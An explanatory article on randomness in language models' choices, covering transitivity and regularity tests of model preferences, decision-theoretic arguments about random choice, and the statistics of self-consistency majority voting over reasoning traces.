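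In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

To check whether pooling the prompts had caused the result, Chawla and colleagues reran the test separately for each of the eight combinations of wording and order. The violations remained. Their size varies widely across models and tasks. The typical excess over chance was 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas and 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. The baseline relies on an approximation that works best when the items' underlying scores are close together, so the smallest excesses may not mean much.

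The second step was to fit several orderings at once with a mixture Bradley–Terry model. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model is the Luce rule applied to pairs. In the mixture, each answer first draws one of up to five orderings, with probability π_k for ordering k. It then flips a fair coin with probability α_k, and otherwise follows the Luce rule with that ordering's scores θ:

P(i over j) = Σ_k π_k · [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) · exp(θ_ik) / (exp(θ_ik) + exp(θ_jk))]

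The researchers summarised the result with an effective number of orderings, exp(−Σ π_k log π_k), which equals 3 if three orderings have equal weight and less if one dominates. They also fitted the model to human answers to the moral dilemmas and found three orderings with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, which give an effective number of 2.57.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
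|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

The asterisks mark four fits that Chawla and colleagues flag for poor convergence, meaning that the estimation did not settle on a reliable answer. The highest numbers are also doubtful, because the method allows at most five orderings and, in simulations with known answers, worked well with up to four but less well with five. DeepSeek-R1's 4.89 is close to that limit, so it is better read as a sign of many orderings than as a count.

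Gemma 4 has one ordering on the moral dilemmas, and OLMo 3 has one on half-lives, but their choices there still violate strong transitivity. A single Bradley–Terry ordering satisfies strong transitivity, with or without the coin flips, so something other than a mixture must be causing these violations.

Predicting hidden answers is a better test than counting the orderings a fit finds. The researchers hid all the answers for a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. In most cases, a mixture of orderings did at least as well as a single ordering. The gains were largest on half-lives and moral dilemmas and small or absent on jokes and cities. The fits had found several orderings there for most models, but these may not be real, since they improved prediction little or not at all.

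### What this result rejects

Chawla and colleagues write that no random utility model can explain the choices they observed, but they use the term only for independent-noise models. In the wider sense, their own mixture is also a random utility model, because each of its orderings follows the Luce rule and a ranking drawn uniformly at random would produce a coin flip between two options. Failing their test, as the refund agent also would, therefore counts against the independent-noise model but not against random utility in general.

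They oppose the common single-scale view, and cite as an example *Utility Engineering* (2025), in which Mazeika and colleagues fit a Thurstonian model to language models' pairwise choices. This model gives each option a score on one scale and adds normally distributed noise.

If the model has one preference scale, it should reverse itself mostly between options of nearly equal value, and adding a second ordering shouldn't help predict its choices on new pairs. If it has several orderings, it can also give split answers on options that are far apart in each of them, such as a child and an executive. An instruction that fixes the priorities should then make one ordering dominate, and the reasoning in a trace should match the ordering behind its answer. Chawla and colleagues suggest checking this last prediction by analysing the topics of reasoning traces, but they haven't yet done so, and they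 say their orderings lack independent validation.

A third explanation, which fits much of the same data, is that a model has one scale but scores some items less consistently than others. Suppose x has a fixed score of 1 and y a fixed score of 0.5, while the score of z varies from run to run around 0, with a standard deviation of 2. The model then picks x over y every time, y over z 60% of the time and x over z 69% of the time. This violates strong transitivity, because 69% is less than 100%, even though the average scores never change. Thurstonian models can give each option its own amount of noise, so a failure of strong transitivity doesn't rule out all of them.

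In a factual task such as ranking cities by population, several orderings can't reflect several sets of values, because each city has only one population. DeepSeek-R1 ranks Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two of its orderings and 41st in its dominant one. Among triples that include Denver, 13.8% violate strong transitivity, compared with 5.7% overall. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, and speak of plural values only for jokes and moral dilemmas. But the statistics look the same in both cases, so the model could be just as confused about a moral dilemma, for example if some reasoning traces overlook that a pedestrian was crossing legally.

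The moral results offer some support for the plural view, because a few of the orderings make sense. The main human ordering favours children and pregnant women, and the second favours doctors and executives. Several orderings are to be expected in data from many different people. Gemma 4's single ordering resembles the main human one, with a rank correlation of 0.68. Gemma 3's two orderings match neither of the human ones. One favours sparing pregnant women but sacrificing a child in a stroller, which is hard to recognise as a system of values.

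### When the menus get larger

Regularity concerns what happens when a menu grows, so comparisons between two options can't test it. *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (Chang, Saito and Zhu, 2026) tested language models against the full set of random utility restrictions, in the wider sense. The paper is mainly about faster algorithms and uses the language models as a demonstration.

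GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash each chose which Apple Watch to buy from menus drawn from a set of 18. The 8,807 menus consisted of every pair, every group of three and a 3% sample of the groups of each larger size. Each model answered 2,000 times per menu, with the watches in a random order each time, for a total of about 17.6 million answers per model.

The complete test described earlier needs choice probabilities for every menu, and 18 watches make more than 262,000 menus, so Chang and colleagues treat the missing probabilities as unknowns. Choices pass if some values for the unknowns satisfy all the conditions. Otherwise, the algorithm finds the nearest choice probabilities that a distribution over rankings could produce and measures the distance to them. The researchers then use 10,000 resampled datasets to judge whether chance could explain that distance.

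Both models failed the test, with p-values of 0.000. The distance was 13.4 for GPT-6 Luna (95% interval 11.9 to 14.8) and 7.2 for DeepSeek V4 Flash (5.5 to 9.0), a difference that is significant at the 10% level. Moving about 10 percentage points of probability from one watch to another on every menu would produce a distance like GPT-6 Luna's, and moving about 5 points would produce one like DeepSeek's. These departures are moderate, and with this much data the test would detect even small ones.

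Choices violate regularity when adding an option raises another option's share. Neither a single scale with noise nor a fixed mixture of orderings can produce such choices, so they are a problem for both sides of the dispute over orderings. But a model with stable preferences could still make them. Suppose a shopper has a fixed ranking of watches but reads only the first two on the list and buys the better one. With only two watches on the list, the shopper never buys the worse one. If we add a third, worse than both, and shuffle the list, the best watch comes last a third of the time, and the shopper then buys the second best. The second-best watch's share rises from 0 to 1/3. A language model could violate regularity in the same way if it pays less attention to parts of a long list, or if its reasoning changes with the menu.

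### Does reasoning first make a difference?

The portfolio and moral-principle tests used models that answered with their first token. The watch prompt allowed only a number in the reply, which rules out visible reasoning there but not a hidden trace beforehand. Only Chawla and colleagues clearly included models that reasoned first, and for those they ignored the trace and recorded the answer that followed it.

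The paper's computing times suggest which models wrote the most. Qwen 3.6 took 89 hours on the four tasks, DeepSeek-R1 took 44, GPT-OSS took 11, and the other four models took at most two hours each. The three slow models have the highest effective numbers of orderings on the moral dilemmas, as one would expect if traces fork toward different considerations, but this pattern doesn't hold on the other tasks. The slow models also don't have larger violations of strong transitivity on the moral dilemmas. GPT-OSS has the smallest of all seven models, and OLMo 3, one of the fastest, has the largest.

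The models also differ in size, developer and training, so comparisons between them can't isolate the effect of reasoning. A better-controlled experiment would give one model the same pairs with reasoning on and off, and sample enough answers in each condition to compare how often it makes each choice. Wasson and colleagues leave open whether deliberation would make choices more transitive, and propose a similar comparison to test this.

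## Is it irrational to choose at random?

Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, choosing at random is a mistake whenever one option is better than the others. The expected loss is often small, and in some situations a random choice does better than any fixed one. But most defences of random choice concern agents that decide to randomise, whereas a language model's decisions vary because software samples its tokens.

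### What a random choice costs

In expected utility theory, a random choice between options is worth the average of their values, weighted by the probability of choosing each. If approving a refund is worth 10 to a company and declining it is worth 6, a fair coin flip between the two is worth 8. A coin biased towards approval is worth closer to 10, but never more than 10. Choosing at random is therefore worse than choosing the best option, unless the options are equally valuable.

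Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, states the argument for any function V that values mixtures. Suppose that V is convex, meaning that for any a and b and any probability r,

V(r·a + (1 − r)·b) ≤ r·V(a) + (1 − r)·V(b).

If a mixture is worth no more than the probability-weighted average of its options' values, it can't be worth more than the best option in it. Expected utility meets this condition because it values a mixture at exactly that average. The argument also assumes that the agent can put probabilities on the possible states of the world, that the world doesn't react to how the agent chooses, and that the agent can work out and carry out the best plan. A defence of randomising has to replace expected utility or drop one of these assumptions.

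The loss depends on the gap d between the options' values. At temperature 1, a Luce chooser picks the worse of two options with probability 1/(1 + e^d) and loses d when it does, so its expected loss is d/(1 + e^d).

| Gap d | Chance of picking the worse option | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 1.28 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.03 |

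The average loss peaks at a gap d of about 1.28, where e^d · (d − 1) = 1. At temperature T, the peak loss is 0.28·T. Errors are frequent only when each one loses little. The average loss can be larger when there are more options. With ten inferior options, each 2 below the best, the chooser picks an inferior one 58% of the time and loses 1.15 on average.

This result depends on the scores tracking true value. Suppose a model's score (logit) for approving is only 0.1 higher than its score for declining, but wrongly declining would lose the company a customer worth $500. The model then declines 48% of the time, at an average cost of about $240. Softmax doesn't prevent this, because the gap between two scores can be small even when the difference in consequences is large.

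### Money pumps when choices are noisy

The money pump is a traditional argument for consistent preferences. A trader offers an agent a series of swaps, each for a small fee, until the agent holds what it started with and has less money. When choice is random, even an agent with a stable preference ordering will sometimes accept every swap.

A Luce chooser that gives x, y and z scores of 2, 1 and 0 picks x over y and y over z 73% of the time, and x over z 88% of the time. Suppose it holds x and the trader offers y, then z, then x again, for 1 cent each, which is too little to affect its choices. The chooser accepts all three swaps with probability 0.27 × 0.27 × 0.88, or about 6%. If the trader offers z, then y, then x instead, the probability is 0.12 × 0.73 × 0.73, which is also about 6%. The two probabilities are equal for any Luce chooser because the differences in score add up to zero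 around a loop.

A second agent picks x over y, y over z and z over x, each 70% of the time. If it holds x and the trader offers z, then y, then x, it accepts all three swaps 34% of the time (0.70³). If the trader offers y, then z, then x, it accepts all three only 3% of the time, so a trader who knows the direction of the cycle can exploit it. The agent may still reason consistently in every run. For example, if its reasoning traces are equally likely to rank the items x-y-z, y-z-x or z-x-y, it has the same cycle of preferences, each holding in 67% of runs.

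If the trader can repeat an offer until the agent accepts, both agents lose money steadily. The stable agent takes about 8.6 offers to complete a loop in the faster direction (1/0.27 + 1/0.27 + 1/0.88) and pays three fees per loop, or about 350 per 1,000 offers. The cyclic agent takes 4.3 offers per loop and pays about 700 fees per 1,000 offers.

The agents differ much more when their choices are less noisy. With single-token choices and a quarter of the original temperature, the stable agent pays only about 27 fees per 1,000 offers, while the cyclic agent pays 967. Larger fees also separate them, because once the fee counts against a swap, every loop contains at least one swap that the stable agent would usually refuse. The cyclic agent favours every swap by 0.85 on the logit scale, so it usually accepts each of the three if the fee is worth less than that.

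The models in the previous section mostly resemble the stable agent, although some of their majority choices cycle. Either kind of agent could protect itself by remembering its earlier trades, but a model that handles each offer in a separate run has no record of them. A customer can exploit this even without trading, by repeating a request. If the refund agent approves 40% of the time and treats every submission as new, a customer who submits the same request up to five times has a 92% chance of approval.

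### When a fixed choice does worse

The best-known defence of randomising comes from game theory. In a penalty kick, the kicker wants to shoot to one side while the goalkeeper dives to the other, and the goalkeeper wants to dive to the side of the shot. If either player commits to a side, the other can exploit it. Both players choose a side by a fair coin flip in the only equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy.

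Icard also gives the standard objection. A kicker who thinks the goalkeeper is even slightly more likely to dive right should shoot left, since a coin flip would waste that information. If the kicker thinks both sides equally likely, flipping a coin is no better than shooting left or right. Icard replies that a kicker may have no time to form a sensible estimate, and that flipping a coin guarantees an even chance whatever the goalkeeper does. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, is less persuaded and concludes that random choice is hard to justify without accepting difficult consequences.

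The objection is weaker when opponents can learn the agent's policy before they act. Suppose a customer who makes a false refund claim gains $50 if the company doesn't check it and loses $150 if it does. If the company checks a random 30% of claims, a false claim loses the customer $10 on average. If it instead checks a fixed 30%, such as all claims above a certain amount, dishonest customers who learn the rule will stay below that amount.

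Icard argues that choosing at random can be rational for an agent with limited memory, even without an opponent. In his example, a driver will pass 35 stop signs, with a 10% chance at each that a police officer is watching. A ticket costs 20, and stopping K times costs 1.1^K because wear on the car compounds. The best plan is to stop at 32 signs and skip any three, which costs about 27.1 on average. A driver with no memory of earlier signs can't follow that plan. For that driver, always stopping costs 28.1 and never stopping costs about 70 on average, but skipping each sign with probability 0.1 lowers the average cost to 27.4.

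The driver's values are consistent with expected utility theory throughout. Randomising helps because the driver can't carry out the best plan, and flipping a coin can produce a mixture of actions that no fixed rule without memory can.

### Preferring the mixture itself

Other defences of random choice depend on rejecting expected utility. In one version of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues' model, the agent picks its favourite mixture of options but is unsure which of several utility functions to use, and judges each lottery by the least favourable one. Mixing can then hedge against that uncertainty.

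A simplified example shows why this breaks regularity. A refund agent scores each decision for loyalty and for policy, and judges a mixture of decisions by the lower of its two average scores.

| Option | Loyalty | Policy | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Decline | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Partial refund | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Coin flip between approving and declining | 5 | 5 | 5 |

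If the agent can only approve or give a partial refund, it always gives the partial refund, since any chance of approval lowers the policy score. If it can also decline, it approves or declines with equal probability. Adding the option to decline raises the probability of approval from 0 to 50%, because approval is useful to this agent only in combination with declining.

The agent has a problem once the coin lands. It rates both approval and refusal below the flip, so by its own standard it should flip again. To benefit from randomizing, it has to commit to the result.

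Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, study an agent that picks its choice probabilities to maximise

Σ_z [u(z)·p(z) − c(p(z))],

where u is the value of each option and c is a convex function that can reward randomising. If c(p) is T·p·log p, the best probabilities are exactly those of the Luce rule at temperature T. With two options worth 1 and 0 and a temperature of 1, always picking the better one scores 1. Picking it 73% of the time has an expected value of only 0.73, but the second term adds 0.58, for a total of 1.31.

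Fudenberg and colleagues interpret the extra term in two main ways. It can represent control costs, where avoiding errors takes effort and the agent accepts some errors to save effort. It can also represent ambiguity, where the agent is unsure of its own true utility and randomises to guard against the worst case. Unlike the hedging agent, this kind of agent satisfies regularity, so a model that passes a regularity test could still be randomising deliberately.

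Fairness is another reason to value a lottery. If two people have equal claims to something that can't be divided, a coin flip gives each an equal chance. A defender of expected utility can account for this by treating "lost a fair draw" and "was passed over" as different outcomes. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) describes an experiment in which people could take €7.50 for themselves alone, give €5 each to themselves and another person, or flip a coin between the two. About a third chose to randomise, compared with 6% when both options involved goods for themselves alone.

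### People who vary their choices knowingly

Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, tested whether people randomise on purpose. They gave 80 students choices between two lotteries. In one part, the same questions came up several times, far apart and without warning, and 90% of the students changed their answer to at least one. In another part, the students answered each question three times in a row and knew it was the same question. Even then, 71% gave different answers to the same question at least once.

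Only one round from these two parts, selected at random, counted for payment. A student who answered A, A and B was therefore twice as likely to get A as B if that question was selected. On some questions, students could also pay 5 cents to have a computer flip a coin, and 29% did so at least once. No one who follows expected utility would pay for this, since choosing the better option without the fee is always worth more than paying for the flip.

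How often students varied their answers depended much more on how hard the options were to compare than on how much better one option was. When the choice was between a sure 17 tokens and an even chance of 17 or 18, only 6% of students varied their answers, although the expected values differed by just half a token. On a question where the expected values differed by 7.25 tokens but neither option was obviously better, 48% did. Differences in expected utility, estimated from each student's attitude to risk, also predicted little of the variation. These results count against the idea that errors are frequent only when the worse option is almost as good.

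Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that most of the variation was deliberate, and most students who varied their consecutive answers said they did so on purpose. But they acknowledge that the test assumes tastes stay fixed from one consecutive question to the next. If tastes fluctuate within those few seconds, a random utility model could also explain the results. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney ran an experiment to separate the competing explanations and attributes most mixing to stochastic choice. Only a small share fits a preference for mixtures or an inability to compare the options.

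### Deciding on a few samples

Random choice can also be a side effect of thinking quickly. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, consider an agent choosing between two actions, one of which is correct. The agent believes that the likelier action is correct with probability p, but it can't calculate p directly. Instead, it imagines k possible states of the world, sampled from its beliefs, and takes the action that is correct in most of them. If q is the chance that most samples favour the likelier action, the agent is right with probability

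q·p + (1 − q)·(1 − p).

When p is 0.7, an agent is right 58% of the time with one sample, 61% with three and 70% if it knows p. If every p from 0.5 to 1 is equally common, average accuracy is 50% for guessing, 67% for one sample, 70% for three and 75% for an agent that knows p, so the first sample provides most of the possible improvement over guessing.

Suppose a correct decision earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 point, and each sample takes a second. If acting takes five seconds, an agent earns more per second by taking one sample per decision (0.056 points) than by taking three (0.050). If acting takes 20 seconds, it earns more by taking three. Vul and colleagues find that with these payoffs, a single sample is best whenever acting takes less than about ten times as long as sampling.

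They also expect people to think harder when more is at stake. Across 25 earlier experiments, people behaved as though they took more samples when the stakes were higher, with a correlation of 0.61.

The argument assumes that samples are independent and come from exactly the right distribution, that sampling uses up only time, and that saving time lets the agent make more decisions. Rare disasters are a further problem because a single sample misses a 1% risk 99% of the time. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* proposes that giving extreme events extra weight, which plain sampling does not do, may be a rational use of limited time.

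### When the randomness comes from a sampling setting

The hedging defence doesn't apply to a language model unless training or the prompt has given it a reason to mix decisions, because sampling tokens doesn't involve comparing a mixture of decisions with the individual decisions. The control-cost defence fails for the final token, since picking the most likely token takes no more computation than sampling one. It applies better to the variation between reasoning traces, because reducing that variation may require longer reasoning.

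Fairness doesn't justify the refund agent's randomness either. Approving one customer's refund doesn't require declining another's, as it would if customers were competing for a single indivisible prize. Even with such a prize, a claimant's odds of being chosen by the model might depend on how well they write, which would make the lottery unfair.

The defence from games does not require an intention to randomise, because checks deter a dishonest customer if they are frequent enough and hard to predict. But a model's odds of checking a claim come from its training and its prompt, so it might check 5% of claims when deterrence requires more than 25%. The odds also have to be right when a model, like the forgetful driver, has no memory of earlier cases. An operator who wants a particular rate can use a random number generated outside the model to decide which claims to check.

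The argument for taking few samples carries over to language models best, because it treats randomness as a result of using a method that takes little computation. A single reasoning trace is roughly like a single sample, though traces may not come from accurate beliefs. The argument for deciding quickly is weaker, since a refund desk receives a limited number of requests and can run several traces at once. In Vul and colleagues' setting, going from one sample to three raises average accuracy by 3.3 percentage points. If traces gave the same gain and cost 1 cent each, the two extra traces would be worth buying whenever an error costs more than about 60 cents.

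According to the expected-utility argument, an agent should choose the best option. Setting the temperature to zero does not reliably achieve this, because always taking the likeliest token can reverse the agent's usual decision, as in the earlier example with two forks.

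## What does a majority vote over reasoning paths compute?

A self-consistency vote, which returns the most frequent answer from several runs, reduces the randomness in a model's decisions without setting the temperature to zero. With enough runs, the winner is almost always the modal answer, the one a single run is most likely to give. The modal answer can still be wrong, and identifying it reliably can take hundreds of runs if another answer is nearly as likely.

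### The procedure

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method, which has four steps:

1. Run the model n times on the same question at a temperature above zero, so that it samples a new reasoning trace each time.
2. Extract the final answer from each output.
3. Count how many outputs gave each answer.
4. Return the answer with the highest count.

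With y_i for the answer from run i, the vote returns

argmax_y Σ_i 1[y_i = y],

where the bracket is worth 1 if run i gave answer y and 0 otherwise. The winner needs more votes than any other answer but not more than half of them, so "plurality vote" would be a more accurate name.

For arithmetic problems, Wang and colleagues took the first number after "The answer is" as each path's answer. They expected voting to help because a hard problem often has several correct routes to the same answer, while mistakes are less likely to lead to the same one.

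Their best-known result is on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Google's PaLM-540B solved 56.5% of them when it always took the most likely token, and 74.4% with a majority vote over 40 traces. The smallest model they tested started at 4.1% and gained only 3.2 percentage points. GSM8K is no longer much of a challenge. *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports about 97% for Gemma 3 27B, a far smaller model than PaLM, with an adaptive version of the vote.

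### Gains on reasoning models

In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) compared single answers with votes over eight traces for eight open-weight models. On MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, voting raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points for reasoning models and 3.5 points for the others. The reasoning models had fewer errors to remove, because they already got about 95% to 96% right with one trace, compared with 84% to 90% for the others. In both groups, the vote removed about a quarter of the errors. On four other benchmarks, it removed 16% of the errors for reasoning models and 9% for the others.

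*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) tested three open reasoning models on 150 recent competition problems. A vote over 16 traces was correct 78.4% of the time, and at least one trace was correct 87.7% of the time. At least one trace was therefore correct in 43% of the cases where the vote was wrong. In the other 57%, no method of choosing among the traces could have found the correct answer.

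Ma and Zhang also generated eight more traces and replaced the original answer if enough of them agreed on a different one. This rarely changed anything, as expected if both batches estimate the same modal answer. Having the model write programs and running them was more useful. When replacing an answer required at least six of eight programs to agree, this method corrected 2.6 errors per 100 cases and overturned no correct answers.

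Voting has helped less in some other settings. In the multi-step agent tasks of *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), voting over three runs added at most 2 points, because a run often doesn't recover from an early wrong action. For Google's Gemini 2.5 models, a paper abstract listed by OpenTrain reports a gain of 0.4% from voting over 20 traces on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. None of these experiments covers the strongest commercial models of late 2026.

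In two studies, giving some traces more weight than others did not reliably beat a plain majority vote. Wang and colleagues weighted each trace by its probability, adjusted for length, and got 74.1% on GSM8K, compared with 74.4% for the plain vote. Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting traces by the model's confidence, on eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations beat the plain vote after correction for the number of comparisons. The weighted votes picked a different answer from the plain vote only 1.5% of the time.

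*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports better results for weighting. A rule that ranks traces by certainty was the most accurate of four voting methods in all nine settings with Qwen models or a small Gemma model, but only when sampling stopped early. With larger Gemma and GPT-OSS models, the best method varied. The study drew up to 256 traces per question, while Althoubi drew eight, which may explain part of the disagreement.

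### Greedy answers and modal answers

Wang and colleagues compared the vote with greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step and so follows a single trace. That trace may not end in the model's usual answer, as in the earlier example with two forks. This can happen even when the model has only one choice to make, if several of the less likely options lead to the same answer.

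Suppose a model can start a problem in five ways. With probability 0.28 it guesses at a pattern, and the guess always leads to the answer 36. It starts with algebra, a table, a diagram or trial and error with probability 0.18 each, and all four lead to 42. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely start, the guess, and returns 36. But 72% of sampled traces end in 42. A majority vote over five traces returns 42 about 86% of the time, and a vote over many traces almost always does.

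Greedy decoding ignores the four less likely routes, while the vote adds them together. This helps if 42 is correct, but if the correct answer is 36, greedy decoding gets it right and the vote gets it wrong.

The modal answer also depends on the temperature. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that as the temperature rose, single answers became less accurate, while votes over many traces became more accurate, often peaking at a temperature near 1. With few traces, a lower temperature worked better because it widened the gap between the leading answers, so fewer traces were enough to identify the modal answer.

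### What more samples cannot fix

Feng, Alonso and Odonnat (2025), in *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models*, call a model "aligned" to a question if its most probable answer is correct. As the number of traces grows, the probability that the majority vote is correct approaches 1 if the model is aligned to the question and 0 if it isn't.

Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, separate the error due to sampling from the error due to the model. Suppose an answer has probability p and receives a share p̂ of the votes from n traces. Let c be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The expected squared difference between the vote share and c is

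E[(p̂ − c)²] = p(1 − p)/n + (p − c)².

The first term comes from sampling and shrinks as n grows, while the second comes from the model and does not depend on n. If the correct answer has probability 0.6, the sampling term is 0.24 with one trace, 0.024 with 10 and 0.006 with 40. The model term is 0.16 in all three cases.

This formula measures how well the vote share indicates whether an answer is correct, not the chance that the vote returns a wrong answer. In the example, a vote over many traces is almost always right, even though the squared error never falls below 0.16. If the correct answer instead had probability 0.3 and a wrong one had 0.5, the vote would almost always be wrong.

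A correct answer can also be so rare that voting has no realistic chance of selecting it. In Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe's *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025), the small model Qwen3-4B solved one competition problem in 2 of 1,024 traces at temperature 0.7 and in none at 0.9. Increasing the number of traces per problem from 1,024 to 13,312 solved no additional problems, even though a single valid correct trace would have counted as a success.

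### The jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out in 1785 how a majority vote depends on the accuracy of the voters. Suppose there are two possible answers and each of n voters independently picks the correct one with probability p. If n is odd, the majority is correct with probability

Σ_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n−k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n.

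| Number of votes | p = 0.6 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 25 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 101 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

*Odds Law* (2026) gives 1 − exp(−2n(p − ½)²) as a simple lower bound on the majority's accuracy when p is above one half. For 101 votes at p = 0.6, the bound is 0.87, well below the true accuracy of 0.98. It still shows that the chance of error shrinks exponentially as votes are added.

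The theorem requires independent voters, and *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) objects that a model tends to repeat its mistakes. If the errors of any two attempts have a correlation of ρ, N attempts are worth only

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent votes. With a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are worth 2.6 votes, and no number of attempts is worth more than 3.3.

Separate runs on one question are independent draws, even if the model makes systematic mistakes. The correlation appears when we pool questions of different difficulty. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and a model is right 70% of the time on three quarters of the questions and 30% of the time on the rest. Its average accuracy is 60%. As the number of runs grows, the accuracy of the majority vote approaches 75%, because the vote succeeds only on the questions where the model is usually right. If the model were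 instead right 60% of the time on every question, the theorem implies that the vote's accuracy would approach 100%. Average accuracy alone therefore doesn't tell us how much a vote will help.

### When two answers are nearly tied

With more than two possible answers, the most likely answer can have a probability well below one half. The number of traces needed to identify it depends mainly on the gap in probability between the top two answers.

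A single run of the refund agent approves 40% of the time, declines 35% and refers 25%. A vote over three traces, with ties broken at random, is barely more predictable, approving 42% of the time, declining 35% and referring 23%. With 100 traces, approvals outnumber declines only about 70% of the time.

To see how many traces are enough, follow approval's lead over refusal. Each trace raises the lead by 1 with probability 0.40, lowers it by 1 with probability 0.35 and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The average change is 0.05, with a variance of 0.7475. If p₁ and p₂ are the top two probabilities and Δ is the gap between them, the number of traces needed for the modal answer to outpoll the runner-up 95% of the time is about

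n ≈ 1.645² · (p₁ + p₂ − Δ²) / Δ².

For the refund agent, this comes to about 800. On the night shift, when refusal leads approval by 0.20, about 65 traces are enough.

An operator usually has to judge from the votes whether the leader is the model's modal answer. Li and colleagues derive a rule for accepting the leader if its share of the vote exceeds the runner-up's by at least 1.16/√n. With 40 traces, the lead must be at least 8 votes. The rule is somewhat too lenient because it treats the two vote counts as independent, even though a vote for one answer cannot also go to the other. For a gap of 0.05, it implies about 540 traces, but the correct figure is about 800.

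Even 800 is enough only if the number of traces is fixed in advance. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Self-Consistency*, study procedures that check the votes after every trace and stop when the evidence is strong enough. To keep the chance of returning the wrong answer below δ, whatever the distribution, such a procedure needs roughly

(4p̄/Δ²) · log(1/δ)

traces when the gap is small and δ is strict, where p̄ is the average of the top two probabilities. For the refund agent and a 5% error rate, this gives about 1,800.

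Using more information from each trace can reduce that number. Huang and colleagues record the probability that the model assigns to each possible answer at the end of a trace, rather than only the answer it samples. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, their method needed 46% to 96% fewer traces than adaptive methods that only count answers. The reduction depends on how widely the probability is still spread across answers when the reasoning ends. If every trace ends with nearly all the probability on one answer, as the refund agent's do, the probabilities add almost no information to the sampled answer. The method also requires access to those probabilities and a known list of possible answers.

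### Using more traces on harder questions

An operator with many questions can save traces by stopping early on the easy ones. Feng and colleagues show that if the modal answer is correct, the chance that a vote misses it falls approximately as exp(−m·n), where n is the number of traces and

m = (√p₁ − √p₂)².

They call m the margin. It is 0.0017 for the refund agent and 0.020 on the night shift.

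The error falls exponentially on each question but much more slowly on average across a large set of questions, because near-ties come to account for most of the remaining error. If gaps close to zero are about as common as slightly larger ones, the average error falls in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many traces. Feng and colleagues found similar power laws in real tests, most clearly on questions where the modal answer was correct.

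If the operator knew every question's margin in advance and could divide the traces accordingly, the average error would fall in proportion to 1/n, so doubling the number of traces would halve it. The best division gives few traces to easy questions, more to close ones, and none to questions so close that the traces would reduce the average error more elsewhere.

In practice the margins are unknown, so adaptive methods estimate them from the votes. Adaptive Self-Consistency calculates the probability that the runner-up is really more common than the leader, and stops sampling when this falls below a threshold. If the first four traces all agree, the probability is 1/32, or about 3%. At five votes to three, it is about 25%. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) describes another method, which stops when all the answers in a recent window agree.

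The more often the vote is checked, the more likely it is to stop too soon on a chance run of matching answers. The refund agent's first four traces all agree about 4% of the time, and in more than 40% of those cases they agree on something other than approval. Feng and colleagues also found that Adaptive Self-Consistency works well with few traces but often stops improving with many.

Their own method, Blend-ASC, divides a fixed number of traces among a set of questions. At each step, it runs the model on a question where the leading answer is still uncertain. Early on, it ranks the questions mainly by the Adaptive Self-Consistency score. As it uses up the traces, it shifts to a more conservative score with better guarantees for large samples.

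| Plain vote to match | Fewer traces at temperature 0.8 | Fewer traces at temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 traces per question | 6.8 times | 3.1 times |
| 128 traces per question | 6.9 times | 4.0 times |

These are averages over six combinations of model and benchmark, and the savings vary widely. At temperature 0.8, Blend-ASC needed 8 traces per question to match a 64-trace vote for one combination and 26 for another. Feng and colleagues counted only questions where the modal answer was correct, and simulated the votes by drawing from 100 stored answers per question. The figures therefore measure how quickly the method finds the modal answer, but not how much it would raise accuracy on a whole benchmark.

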